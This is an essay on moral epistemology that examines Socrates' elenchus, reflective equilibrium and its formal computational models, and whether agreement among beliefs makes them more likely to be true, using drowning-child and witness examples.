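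It is also unclear whether people have these deep beliefs before Socrates questions them. Krishna (2014), in *The Morality of Common Sense*, argues that Socrates' questions make people ask themselves what to believe, rather than uncovering a fixed stock of opinions. If that is right, Polemarchus may have been making up his mind about harm and justice as he answered, in which case his agreement tells us little about what he believed beforehand.

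Santana's dissertation, *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), looks for the support in the conversation itself. Socrates and the other speaker both accept the premises, but only the other speaker accepts the thesis. For Santana, their agreement is "corroborative" if both are trying to reach the truth and say what they really think. A later paper by Santana compares this to two people who see someone in the distance. If both think it is Jones, each has more reason to believe it. Mere popularity is different, because people may accept a popular opinion without asking whether it is true.

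Unlike Kraut's reply, this one answers Reeve directly, because it gives a general reason to trust the premises more than the thesis. But two observers corroborate each other only if each is at least somewhat reliable and they haven't both made the same mistake for the same reason. If two people think they see Jones but can see only a coat that he and many others wear, the second report adds little to the first. Reeve doubts whether people are reliable on moral questions at all, and Thrasymachus' argument suggests a shared source of error. Santana would also have to explain why the others who agreed with Polemarchus' definition don't count. Socrates had not questioned them, but some may have thought about it sincerely.

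In 2006, Michael Forster tried to do without independent premises by reviving Robinson's view that Socrates sometimes shows that a thesis contradicts itself. On this reading, the other beliefs that Socrates draws out are part of what the speaker means by his thesis. For example, if Polemarchus uses "harming people" to mean making them worse in human virtue, he cannot deny that harming people makes them worse in that respect without changing what he means by "harming".

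This reading would avoid Reeve's objection, because a self-contradictory thesis is false whatever else is true. But it makes the refutation narrower, because Socrates has not refuted someone who means something different by "harm" and counts robbing an enemy as harming him. The reading also has to treat the claim that just people cannot make others unjust as part of what Polemarchus means by justice, although it looks much more like a separate opinion about what just people can do.

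### Refuting the speaker instead

Hugh Benson thinks that an elenchus tests whether a person is wise and does not refute a thesis. Socrates examines people who claim to be wise, or whom others consider wise. In *Socratic Method*, Benson (2009) counts 34 people whom Socrates questions in these dialogues. Of these, 21 have some claim to wisdom, which Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, but only seven admit their ignorance.

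Benson's main argument is that Socrates requires nothing of the premises or the thesis except that the other speaker believes them. To Socrates, then, they are all equally credible, so the elenchus shows only that they are not all true. Benson adds that knowing about a subject requires consistent beliefs about it. Socrates can therefore conclude that a speaker with inconsistent beliefs lacks the knowledge he claims, without knowing which of the beliefs is false.

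This concedes Reeve's objection with respect to the thesis, but gives Socrates a conclusion that does not depend on the truth presupposition. That conclusion still depends on Benson's principle that knowledge requires consistency, which is probably too strong for large sets of beliefs. The writer in the preface paradox has inconsistent beliefs about his subject but may know a great deal about it. The principle is much more plausible for a handful of beliefs about what one virtue is, because someone who understood the virtue should be able to see how the beliefs fit together.

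Benson's account of what Socrates thinks he is doing fits some passages better than others. Santana pointed out in 2007 that Socrates ends his argument with Polemarchus by saying that the definition is false, and expects him to abandon it. Socrates must therefore accept the premises himself. Benson can reply that Socrates sometimes argues in other ways, but that does not explain this case. Perhaps Socrates claimed more than his argument had shown.

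### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

If consistency guaranteed truth, Socrates would need no separate support for his premises. *Socratic Elenchus and the Coherence Theory of Truth* argues that this is the only solution to the problem, and that it requires a coherence theory of truth. The strongest form of this theory says that all the beliefs in a consistent set are true. But A and B from the drowning-child example are consistent, and so are A and C, which together rule out B. The theory would therefore make B true for someone who believes A and B but false for someone who believes A and C, which conflicts with the realism that Reeve attributes to Socrates.

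Davidson wanted a weaker connection between consistency and truth. In his essay on Plato, inspired by Vlastos's article, he accepts that the elenchus by itself leads at best to consistency. He warns that since some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, making them consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge". Yet he thinks that Plato returned to the elenchus late in his career as a way of finding out how to live. Davidson thinks Plato relied on the assumption that "there is enough truth in everyone" to give us hope of learning what the good life is (quoted in Gjesdal 2014, *Davidson and Gadamer on Plato's Dialectical Ethics*).

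This is close to Reeve's truth presupposition, and Davidson had a general argument for something like it. He gave it most fully in the 1983 paper *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*, which he later included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. The argument begins with an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She can observe which sentences he accepts and in what circumstances. But she can't work out what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean, or what they mean without some idea of what he believes.

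According to Davidson, she can escape this circle only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it starts raining, she takes it to mean that it is raining. If she were free to suppose that it means the sun is shining and that he is always wrong about the weather, nothing he did would support one translation over another. Once she understands him, she can discover particular mistakes, but only by taking most of his other beliefs to be true.

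So far this shows only that the speaker must mostly agree with the interpreter, who could be wrong herself. Davidson answers that what the simplest beliefs are about depends on their usual causes. If rain regularly causes a belief, then in the basic cases it is a belief about rain, and usually true. He concludes that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false, so a belief that fits with most of a person's other beliefs is likely to be true. Critics reply that the argument rules out widespread error too easily, by making truth part of the conditions for having beliefs.

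Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it may not apply to moral beliefs. If someone had ten thousand beliefs and two hundred of them were moral, all the moral ones could be false and 98% of the person's beliefs could still be true. Davidson needs a separate reason to think that a person's moral beliefs are mostly true.

Davidson tries to provide one in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), a posthumous collection. Interpreting a person means working out what he wants and values as well as what he believes, and an interpreter can do this only if she shares many of his evaluations. According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to the book, Davidson concludes that values are as objective as beliefs, and that people can disagree about values only within a framework they largely share. He does not conclude that values are objects in the world.

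This argument has some merit. Suppose a traveller hears people use a word for actions they punish and feel ashamed of. She will probably translate it as "wrong", even if they apply it to some things she thinks harmless. If they never applied it to anything she could imagine objecting to, she might doubt the translation. But she may rely mainly on how they use the word to blame one another and guide what they do, and they could still be mistaken about which actions are wrong in many cases. Many of the evaluations she and they must share may also be ordinary ones, such as wanting food and disliking pain. Agreement about these does not show that Polemarchus is right about whether justice can make people unjust.

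The causal part of the argument is also weaker for moral beliefs. Rain causes people to believe that it is raining, but it is much less clear that an action's wrongness causes people to believe that it is wrong, because their upbringing could produce the belief whether or not it was true. Davidson's argument therefore gives some support to the idea that people who can discuss morality share several basic evaluations, but not to the claim that most of their moral beliefs are true in the sense that matters to a realist.

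Even if most of a person's moral beliefs are true, that does not tell us which belief to give up in a particular conflict, since any of them could be an exception. It doesn't even guarantee that removing inconsistencies is worthwhile. Suppose someone has a hundred beliefs, ninety of them true. Her beliefs include ten separate inconsistent trios, each with one false belief and two true ones. If she drops one belief at random from each trio, she can expect to lose about seven true beliefs and three false ones. The proportion of her beliefs that are true rises from 90% to about 93%, but the number of true beliefs falls from 90 to about 83.

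She can better identify which belief is false if one belief conflicts with many others. Suppose one of her beliefs conflicts with five separate pairs of other beliefs, and all eleven beliefs began with an independent 90% chance of being true. If that belief is true, every one of the five pairs must contain a falsehood, which is very unlikely, so the chance that the belief is false is about 99.8%. This is the most favourable case for Socrates, who often uses several arguments against the same thesis.

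But the result depends on how reliable the other beliefs are. If each of the ten others had a 30% chance of being true, the same five contradictions would leave the first belief with only a 15% chance of being false. A citizen of a slave-owning city who came to believe that slavery was unjust would probably find that it conflicted with much of what he had learned about property, law and the household. If he assumed that most of those beliefs were true, he would give up the belief about slavery.

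## How does reflective equilibrium decide which belief to give up?

Socrates picks out one belief and uses the person's other beliefs to test it. Reflective equilibrium doesn't divide beliefs this way. Someone who follows this method may change either her moral judgements or her principles when they conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, so if philosophers have a way of telling which of several conflicting beliefs to give up, we should expect to find it here.

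### From logic to ethics

Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), writing about deductive and inductive logic. We defend a particular inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, but then the rule needs a defence too. Goodman answered that rules and inferences justify each other. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, quote his formula: "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept", and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. The formula doesn't cover cases where we are unwilling to give up either the rule or the inference.

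John Rawls brought the idea into ethics. In a 1951 paper he started from the moral judgements of "competent judges", and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the method its name. In the book, Rawls asks which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, their social position or their idea of a good life. He tests his description of this choice by checking whether the resulting principles match our convictions about justice. If they don't, we can change either the description or the convictions. We are sure, for example, that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and any theory of justice has to fit these convictions. But Rawls called even these "provisional fixed points", because we might later revise them. We are much less sure how to distribute wealth, so we should be readier there to let the principles guide us.

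In a 1974 lecture, Rawls added that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, from particular cases to abstract principles, so the method does not always favour cases over principles. He also set aside the question of moral truth and described the search for equilibrium as "a kind of psychology", an investigation of the moral outlook people would have after reflection. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that most later writers ignored this and treated the method as a way of justifying beliefs. Reeve's objection applies only to this later use. We could describe a person's moral outlook accurately even if all her moral beliefs were false, but the description would hardly justify them.

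In a 1979 article, Norman Daniels set out the version of reflective equilibrium that most philosophers now discuss. He treated it as a way of choosing between moral theories, and gave a larger role to arguments from outside the judgements those theories organize.

### The steps

The method usually begins by keeping only considered judgements. For Rawls, these are judgements people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also discards judgements made hesitantly or with little confidence, a rule known as the confidence constraint.

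This filter could settle the conflict between A, B and C before any reflection. Anyone who buys luxuries stands to gain from C, the belief that buying them is permissible, so a strict reader of Rawls might exclude C. If the person was also hesitant about B, the belief that no difference between the near and the distant child matters, the confidence constraint would exclude B too. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgement likely to be given up later, but is no reason to exclude it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. The constraint would exclude the judgements that might have corrected his outlook. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter, in ethics and elsewhere.

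Some philosophers would make the filter stricter and exclude judgements that are inconsistent or unjustified. But to apply such a filter to A, B and C, we would already have to know which of them to exclude. Most defenders of the method reply that the purpose of the whole process is to decide what is justified, so the filter should not do it in advance.

The next step is to look for principles that would explain the remaining judgements, and to revise whichever side seems weaker when a principle and a judgement clash. In *Methodology*, a chapter on method in bioethics, DeGrazia and Millum give an example about consent. Someone proposes that people act involuntarily whenever something external causes them to act. But if you agree to tutor a student for a reasonable fee, the offer of money caused you to agree, and you surely acted voluntarily. DeGrazia and Millum expect most people to reject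 the principle, because they are confident about the case, they can easily think of similar ones, and the principle looks oversimplified. In other conflicts it is reasonable to keep the principle. DeGrazia and Millum reject some common intuitions about how we may treat animals, because they are surer that the well-being of every sentient creature matters.

A person can amend a belief instead of giving it up entirely. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who is deciding between a roughly utilitarian theory of economic justice and one close to Rawls's. She could accept the utilitarian theory by giving up her beliefs that hard work deserves a reward and that we should not interfere with people's harmless economic choices. Her belief that nobody is morally responsible for anything supports giving them up. But she is more confident of her ethical beliefs than of her views about free will,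 so she chooses the Rawlsian theory and amends several beliefs to fit it. For example, she no longer thinks that taxes should provide everyone with a good life, only that they should pay for education and healthcare. She keeps more of what she believed this way, but the result depends on her greater confidence in her ethical beliefs.

People who only match principles to their initial judgements, with minor corrections, reach what Rawls and Daniels call a narrow equilibrium. A wide equilibrium also takes in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about other subjects. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all of these, so he treated wide equilibrium as an ideal to approach. The gambler's fallacy, an example in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), shows what the background theories add. A man thinks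 that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a run of reds, and accepts a general rule to that effect. His rule and his judgements agree, but if he also accepts probability theory, he has a reason to reject both, because the theory implies that earlier spins make no difference.

Daniels's examples for ethics include theories of what a person is. Rawls assumed that people are separate in a way that prevents a benefit to one person from making up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between people are less deep than we suppose, which favours utilitarian principles that add up benefits and harms across people. Someone who accepts one of these theories has a reason to prefer some moral principles to others, whatever she thinks about saving drowning children.

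This only helps if the background theory has some support of its own. Daniels therefore added an independence constraint, which requires background theories to rest at least partly on judgements other than the ones the principles already fit. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She defends it by arguing that people should be badly off only through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for any choice. If her only reason for denying responsibility is her original conviction, her defence gives the principle no further support. Michael DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary, because anyone who invented theories to suit her judgements would not be following the method anyway. But people can argue in a circle without noticing. In the drowning-child example, someone who wants to keep C can always think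 of a theory on which distance matters, but under the constraint she needs other grounds for it.

If Polemarchus had used this method, he could have questioned the premises about harm and virtue as readily as his definition of justice. He could also have returned to the definition later, since dropping a belief is as provisional as keeping one. The method therefore does not assume that any particular premise is true, although many of its defenders assume that some judgements are somewhat credible on their own.

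### Two equilibria from the same three beliefs

Suppose Helen and Paul both believe A, B and C, and both are surest of A, the belief that you must save the child in the pond.

To explain A, Helen tries the principle that you must save a life whenever you can do so with little sacrifice. It implies A, fits B and contradicts C. She cannot think how distance could make a child's death matter less. She also notices that C is convenient for her, and that most people she knows have never questioned it. She gives up C and decides that she was wrong to think a common habit was permissible.

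Paul tries the same principle but notices that it applies again after every donation, because there is always another child. He would have to keep giving until the next donation was no longer a small sacrifice. He finds this harder to believe than the principle. He decides instead that people must rescue anyone they meet in immediate danger, if the sacrifice is small, but owe distant people only a fair share of what everyone together should give. They may spend the rest as they like. He supports this with the theory that morality exists to provide rules people can follow while leading lives of their own. He gives up B, because on this view it matters whether you have come across the child yourself.

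Both have done what the method requires. Each has principles that agree with the remaining judgements, an argument for those principles, and some explanation of why the rejected belief had seemed true. Neither considered dropping A for long, so their confidence in A ruled out one of the three repairs. But they followed the same method to opposite conclusions about C. Helen cared more about having a single simple principle, and Paul cared more about keeping the ordinary judgements he started with.

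### Putting numbers on it

In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned this kind of trade-off into a formal model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed list of sentences, their negations, and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may be inconsistent, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory three scores, each with a maximum of 1.

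- **Account** measures how well the theory matches the commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but the person has no view on.
- **Systematicity** measures how much follows from how few principles. A theory with one principle scores 1. For larger theories, we take the number of principles minus one, divide by the number of sentences in the content, square the result and subtract it from 1.
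- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives. There is a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, but none for new ones.

To get the scores for account and faithfulness, we divide the total penalty by the number of sentences (not counting negations), square the result and subtract it from 1. The overall score, Z, is a weighted average:

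Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. The computer finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. No step can lower the score and there are only finitely many combinations, so the process always ends. It does not always reach the highest possible score. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination a full equilibrium when it has the highest possible score and its commitments are exactly what its theory implies.

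In one of their examples, sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 but rules out 4. Someone who accepts 2, 3, 4 and 5 therefore contradicts herself and must give up either 2 or 4. The best outcome drops 2, because sentence 1 explains 3, 4 and 5 together, whereas 2 does not combine well with her other commitments. In another example, she starts with 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which fit the two rival principles, 1 and 2, equally well. Two outcomes tie for the best score, and the computer picks one at random.

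If the list contained only A, B and C, the model would give all three minimal repairs the same score, whatever the weights, because the three beliefs are interchangeable in the contradiction. We have to include Helen's and Paul's principles and at least one more judgement to distinguish their outcomes. Suppose both also began with D, the belief that you may pay for your own child's music lessons with money that would save a distant child. Helen has to give up both C and D because they conflict with her principle. Paul can keep C and D, but he needs two principles, one about rescue and one about fair shares.

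The table shows scores for the two outcomes in a simplified version of the model. Account is the share of a person's final judgements that her theory implies, systematicity is 1 divided by the number of principles, and faithfulness is the share of the four starting judgements that she keeps. The first set of weights comes from the examples of Beisbart and colleagues. The second is one of several that Freivogel tried in simulations with the full model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023).

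| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen keeps A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.95** | 0.78 |
| Paul keeps A, C and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | **0.84** |

Helen's outcome scores higher than Paul's whenever systematicity has more than half the weight of faithfulness. Otherwise, Paul's scores at least as high. The contradiction is the same in both columns, so it cannot determine which outcome scores higher.

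This scoring also has a defect, because it counts every judgement equally although people are much surer of A than of the others. Consider the theory that nobody ever has to give up property to save a life. It has one principle, implies B, C and D, and denies only A. It scores 0.98 with the first weights and 0.89 with the second, and so beats both Helen and Paul, although hardly anyone would accept it. The published model also counts judgements equally, a limitation that Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge and say would be easy to remove. If we count A three times as much as each other judgement when we measure faithfulness, Helen comes first with the first weights (0.97 against 0.95 for the new theory) and Paul with the second (0.88 against 0.85 for Helen). Taking account of people's greater confidence in A therefore eliminates the new theory, but whether Helen or Paul comes first still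 depends on the weights.

Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways of setting the weights but do not choose between them. The weights might be part of the method itself, they might depend on the topic, or each person might choose her own. If people choose their own, the method fits more of their actual reasoning, but it gives them little specific advice and may look arbitrary.

A strong preference for simplicity can even remove a belief that contradicts nothing. Freivogel gives an example with three judgements about killing one person to save five. A judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, and another bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to stop it. These judgements are consistent. But with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the process reverses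 the judgement about diverting the trolley, because it ends with the single principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

### How often people end up in the same place

Freivogel used the model to test how often the method leads to a single answer. He ran it 26,000 times, using two random starting points for each of 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences. About half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. So if a person with fixed starting beliefs and weights reached a full equilibrium, she usually had a unique answer.

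Different starting points seldom led to the same answer. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium, and only 27% of these pairs reached the same one. He also used a looser test that counts two people's beliefs as compatible if they could all be true together. Among pairs in which both people reached equilibrium, the compatible share rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise came from the method removing inconsistencies within each person's beliefs, not from growing agreement, because an inconsistent set cannot be compatible with any other. A separate measure of similarity between the two people's beliefs rose only slightly.

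Freivogel also tested the charge that the method can justify anything. He took 30 random sets of logical relations and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different equilibria. But in all 30 cases, every sentence belonged to one equilibrium and its negation to another. So whichever belief we choose, some people could keep it and others could end up denying it, all by following the method correctly.

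The weights also affected agreement. With the first set of weights in the table above, which favours systematicity, 34% of the pairs reached the same equilibrium. With the second set, which gives much more weight to faithfulness, only 15% did. People who strongly prefer simple theories will tend to converge on the same few theories, but their agreement is a sign of truth only if simple moral theories are more likely to be true. DeGrazia and Millum remark that philosophers have paid little attention to whether preferring simplicity is justified in ethics.

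Other models have produced less agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built one in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, but found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes further work by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which people see how others have judged the same cases. The more they communicate, the more likely they are to settle on the same principle. But agreement is weaker evidence when people follow each other's verdicts than when they judge separately.

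These results come from small artificial examples, so we should not read the percentages as estimates for real people. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants over a wide range of settings. They drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform, because the results depended so heavily on the weights and the number of sentences.

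### Is it a problem that there is more than one answer?

Rawls conceded in 1971 that even one person might not have a unique equilibrium, and that the judgements she starts with or "the course of reflection itself" might affect which one she reaches. He set the matter aside. Critics have argued ever since that a method with several possible results cannot tell us what to believe.

T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's leading defenders, replies that we should look for where two people diverged. Helen and Paul began with the same judgements and diverged when Paul thought about repeated donations. If Helen had not considered these, she now has a reason to reconsider her principle. If she has considered them and still finds her view more plausible, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, Scanlon would say the two views may be equally justified. He regards this as pluralism about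 justification, which does not imply that truth is relative to each person.

Beisbart and Brun largely agree. Some differences arise because people have different background theories or theoretical goals, start from different judgements, deal with conflicts in a different order, or have to break a tie. They argue that no theory of justification could remove all these differences. Physicists, for example, have several rival solutions to the measurement problem in quantum mechanics, each better than the others by some standards, and nobody thinks a new theory of justification is the remedy.

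This is a good defence of the claim that Helen and Paul are both justified. But Helen now thinks C is false and Paul thinks it is true, so if moral realism is correct, either Helen or Paul is mistaken. Physicists can at least hope for an experiment that will favour one of their theories. Helen and Paul have already used everything the method offers without finding out which of them still holds a false belief.

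Kauppinen and Hirvelä make a stronger version of the complaint. Many accounts of the method do not specify how people should adjust their beliefs, so two people with the same starting point may make different changes for no good reason. A rule against ad hoc changes, meaning those made only to save a favoured view, would exclude very little if each person decided by her own standards what counts as ad hoc.

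DeGrazia and Millum offer a partial remedy: ask whether the revised principle applies to new cases. In their consent example, someone could rescue the principle by adding "unless they want a tutoring job", but this resolves only the case that prompted the revision. If we instead say that people act involuntarily when they do not endorse the external cause, we can test the new principle on many other cases. Paul's revision meets this standard because it also applies to someone who watches a child drown on a live video and could pay a nearby stranger to help. But Helen's principle applies to new cases too, so the test does not decide between them.

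### Is the method empty?

In 2005 Singer called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous". He had argued that some of our intuitions have a suspect origin, and defenders of the method replied that people could include his argument among their background theories. But if the method can accommodate every criticism of how people reason about ethics, it seems to involve no more than considering everything and believing what seems best. Raz had argued in 1982 that it takes us back to ordinary philosophical argument and so is not a distinct method.

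Scanlon accepts most of this charge. He says that the method provides a "level playing field" on which judgements and principles of every kind compete for our acceptance. But he thinks it still forbids declaring one class of judgements justified before the process begins, or excluding a class of considered judgements in advance. Scanlon's version therefore rules out Singer's 1974 suggestion that we might forget our particular moral judgements and start from axioms as close to self-evident as possible.

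Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, but not the kind that would help with A, B and C. Considering all three on equal terms doesn't tell us how to choose among them. The formal model does provide a way to choose, so it isn't empty, but it relies on fixed weights that come from neither logic nor the idea of equilibrium.

Beisbart and Brun think that critics ask too much when they expect the method itself to determine which intuitions are credible. They compare it with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists don't have to list the reliable processes, because other research can identify them. Similarly, a wide equilibrium can include theories about memory, testimony or moral intuition as background theories. The comparison is fair, but it means that someone deciding whether to trust A more than C has to look to those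 theories for the answer.

In their 2024 paper, they consider eight common objections and conclude that a single version of the method can survive all of them. In this version, every belief remains open to revision, and a person's final position has to meet four conditions. Her judgements and principles must cohere with each other and with her background theories. The theory must serve goals such as simplicity and wide scope. The final judgements must respect the starting ones enough that she has not changed the subject. And some of those final judgements must have credibility that does not come from fitting with the rest.

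Beisbart and Brun claim less for this version of the method than Socrates claimed for the elenchus. They hold that it gives us the kind of justification we need to understand a subject, and that this justification need not make our beliefs more likely to be true. Other defenders, such as Folke Tersman, still want the method to lead towards moral truth. Beisbart and Brun also say that philosophers have hardly begun to work out rules for adjusting beliefs, and they leave open how much independent credibility the final judgements need.

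## Does agreement among beliefs count for anything if none is credible to begin with?

Beisbart and Brun require that some of a person's final judgements have credibility that doesn't come from fitting with the rest. Richard Brandt complained in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that nobody had given a reason to think moral judgements have any such credibility. People who seek reflective equilibrium usually protect the beliefs they are surest of, but Brandt saw no reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium). A belief has this kind of credibility only if a person's holding it makes it more likely to be true, and people can be sure of things for reasons unrelated to their truth.

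This question is the modern form of Reeve's objection. Reeve saw little reason to think that Polemarchus' sincere beliefs were true. Brandt raised the same doubt about the judgements from which any of us begin, and later wrote that reflective equilibrium seems to be only "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed the point with the extreme example of someone who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random now and then. She is calm and well informed, has nothing to gain, and feels sure, so her belief meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement. Suppose she then follows the method correctly and still believes it. Kelly and McGrath think her belief is unreasonable, and that the method therefore accepts too many starting judgements.

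Yuri Cath replied that a single perverse judgement about killing would not last, because it would clash with nearly everything else the person believed about killing. Someone who still holds it after reflection must have started with a whole set of bad judgements, and probably bad background theories too. She is very wrong, but Cath says it isn't obvious that she is also unreasonable. Kauppinen and Hirvelä call her Anna and compare her with Bella, who holds the same belief but has never examined it. Anna has at least inquired responsibly, and they ask what more she could have done.

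These are fair defences of Anna's conduct. But they give us no reason to think that reflection brings anyone closer to the truth, and in Anna's case it plainly didn't. To find such a reason, we need to know when agreement among beliefs is evidence that they are true.

### Beliefs as witnesses

In 1946, C. I. Lewis suggested a comparison with witnesses. If several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story may be very probable, although none of them would have convinced us alone. We can work out exactly when this happens.

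Belief B in the drowning-child example is that no difference between a distant dying child and a near one matters morally. Suppose Helen considers several pairs of cases, and each time it seems to her that the difference between the children doesn't matter. We can treat each judgement as a witness who testifies to B with probability *p* if B is true and *q* if B is false. The witnesses are independent if, once we fix whether B is true, what one says doesn't affect what the others are likely to say.

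By Bayes's theorem, each testimony multiplies the odds on B by *p*/*q*, so after *n* of them:

odds on B = starting odds × (*p*/*q*)ⁿ

If the starting odds are even, with *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, each judgement multiplies the odds by 1.5. After two judgements the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69, and after three they are 3.375 to 1, or about 0.77. The table shows the results for these and other rates.

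| Judgements that agree | 0.6 if true, 0.4 if false | Equal rates | 0.4 if true, 0.6 if false | 0.6 and 0.4, but a 10% chance of one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

If the rates are equal, Helen is just as likely to make these judgements when B is false as when it is true, so no number of them changes the probability of B. If the rates are reversed, each further judgement in favour of B makes B less likely. Anna may be in this position, becoming surer of something false as she brings more of her judgements into line with one another.

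The last column allows for a 10% chance that all the judgements come from one source, such as a single teacher, in which case only the first counts as evidence and the others repeat it. Agreement still helps up to a point, but ten agreeing judgements support B less than three do. Even if B were true, ten independent witnesses with these rates would all testify to it only about 0.6% of the time, whereas ten copies of one testimony always match. So if ten judgements agree, they are about 95% likely to share a source.

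Helen cannot tell from agreement among her judgements whether they tend to be right or wrong. Three independent judgements on a yes-or-no question are unanimous 28% of the time, whether each is right 60% of the time or only 40%. Someone who finds that her moral beliefs fit together well therefore cannot tell from this which of the two cases she is in.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that philosophers widely regard basic moral truths as necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. A realist might therefore object that the model gives no clear meaning to Helen's chance of accepting B "if B is false". But we can read the rates as Helen's record across many moral questions, so that she accepts 60% of the true claims she considers and 40% of the false ones. The even starting odds express our own uncertainty, as when a mathematician gives a conjecture a 50% chance of being true.

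### Can agreement create credibility?

Lewis thought each witness needed at least a little credibility for agreement to have any effect. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that if the witnesses are really independent and their stories match closely enough, the only available explanation is that the story is true, however little we trusted each witness beforehand.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson gives a proof, developed from an earlier one by Michael Huemer, that Lewis was right on the usual definitions. If one report by itself leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, then by Bayes's theorem the witness must be equally likely to make the report whether or not the claim is true, so *p* equals *q*. If the same holds for a second, independent witness, the two reports multiply the odds by 1 twice, and the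 probability still doesn't change. Agreement can therefore make a claim more probable only if the reports already have some credibility individually.

Huemer gave the first version of this proof in 1997 but later rejected it as a refutation of coherentism, the view that beliefs can be justified by their coherence alone. He now thinks it defines individual credibility and independence badly. He suggests that a report lacks credibility of its own if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged when we also know that the other witness did *not* make the same report. He counts the witnesses as independent if, given the first witness's report, the second is more likely to make the same report if the claim is true than if it is false. Huemer showed that both conditions can hold in a case where two matching reports raise the claim's probability.

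This helps less than it seems to. Suppose we have heard one witness but not yet the other. The claim's probability is then an average of its probability if the second witness agrees, which is higher than at the start, and its probability if the second does not, which is the same as at the start. That average must be higher than at the start, so a single report already counts in the claim's favour. Huemer can say that the report counts only because it makes agreement more likely. But the witnesses must still be more likely to make their reports when the claim is true, and Brandt says nobody has shown this about moral beliefs.

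William Roche offers another defence of BonJour, arguing that BonJour required only that each report, on its own, leave the claim with a 50% chance of being true. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten suspects, where we have as much reason to think each witness is a liar as a truth-teller. The witnesses independently name Smith. If the suspects were equally likely to be guilty at first, and a liar picks one of the innocent ones at random, Smith's probability of guilt rises from 10% to 50% after one report, to 90% after two, and to about 99% after three.

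So witnesses who are wrong half the time can together make us nearly certain. But here each report is good evidence on its own, because being right half the time is a good record when there are ten possible answers. The same record is worthless when there are only two, as when the question is whether B is true. The result also depends on whom the liars name. If every liar named Smith whenever he was innocent, his probability of guilt would stay at 10% however many people accused him.

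Ted Poston rejects the proof for a different reason. He argues that it depends on the probabilistic framework and does not apply to theories on which beliefs cohere by explaining one another. His argument may save coherentism as an account of what makes a belief reasonable. But Reeve wanted a reason to think that Polemarchus' premises were true, and it is hard to see how mutual explanation could give him one without making the premises more probable.

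### Is the more coherent set more likely to be true?

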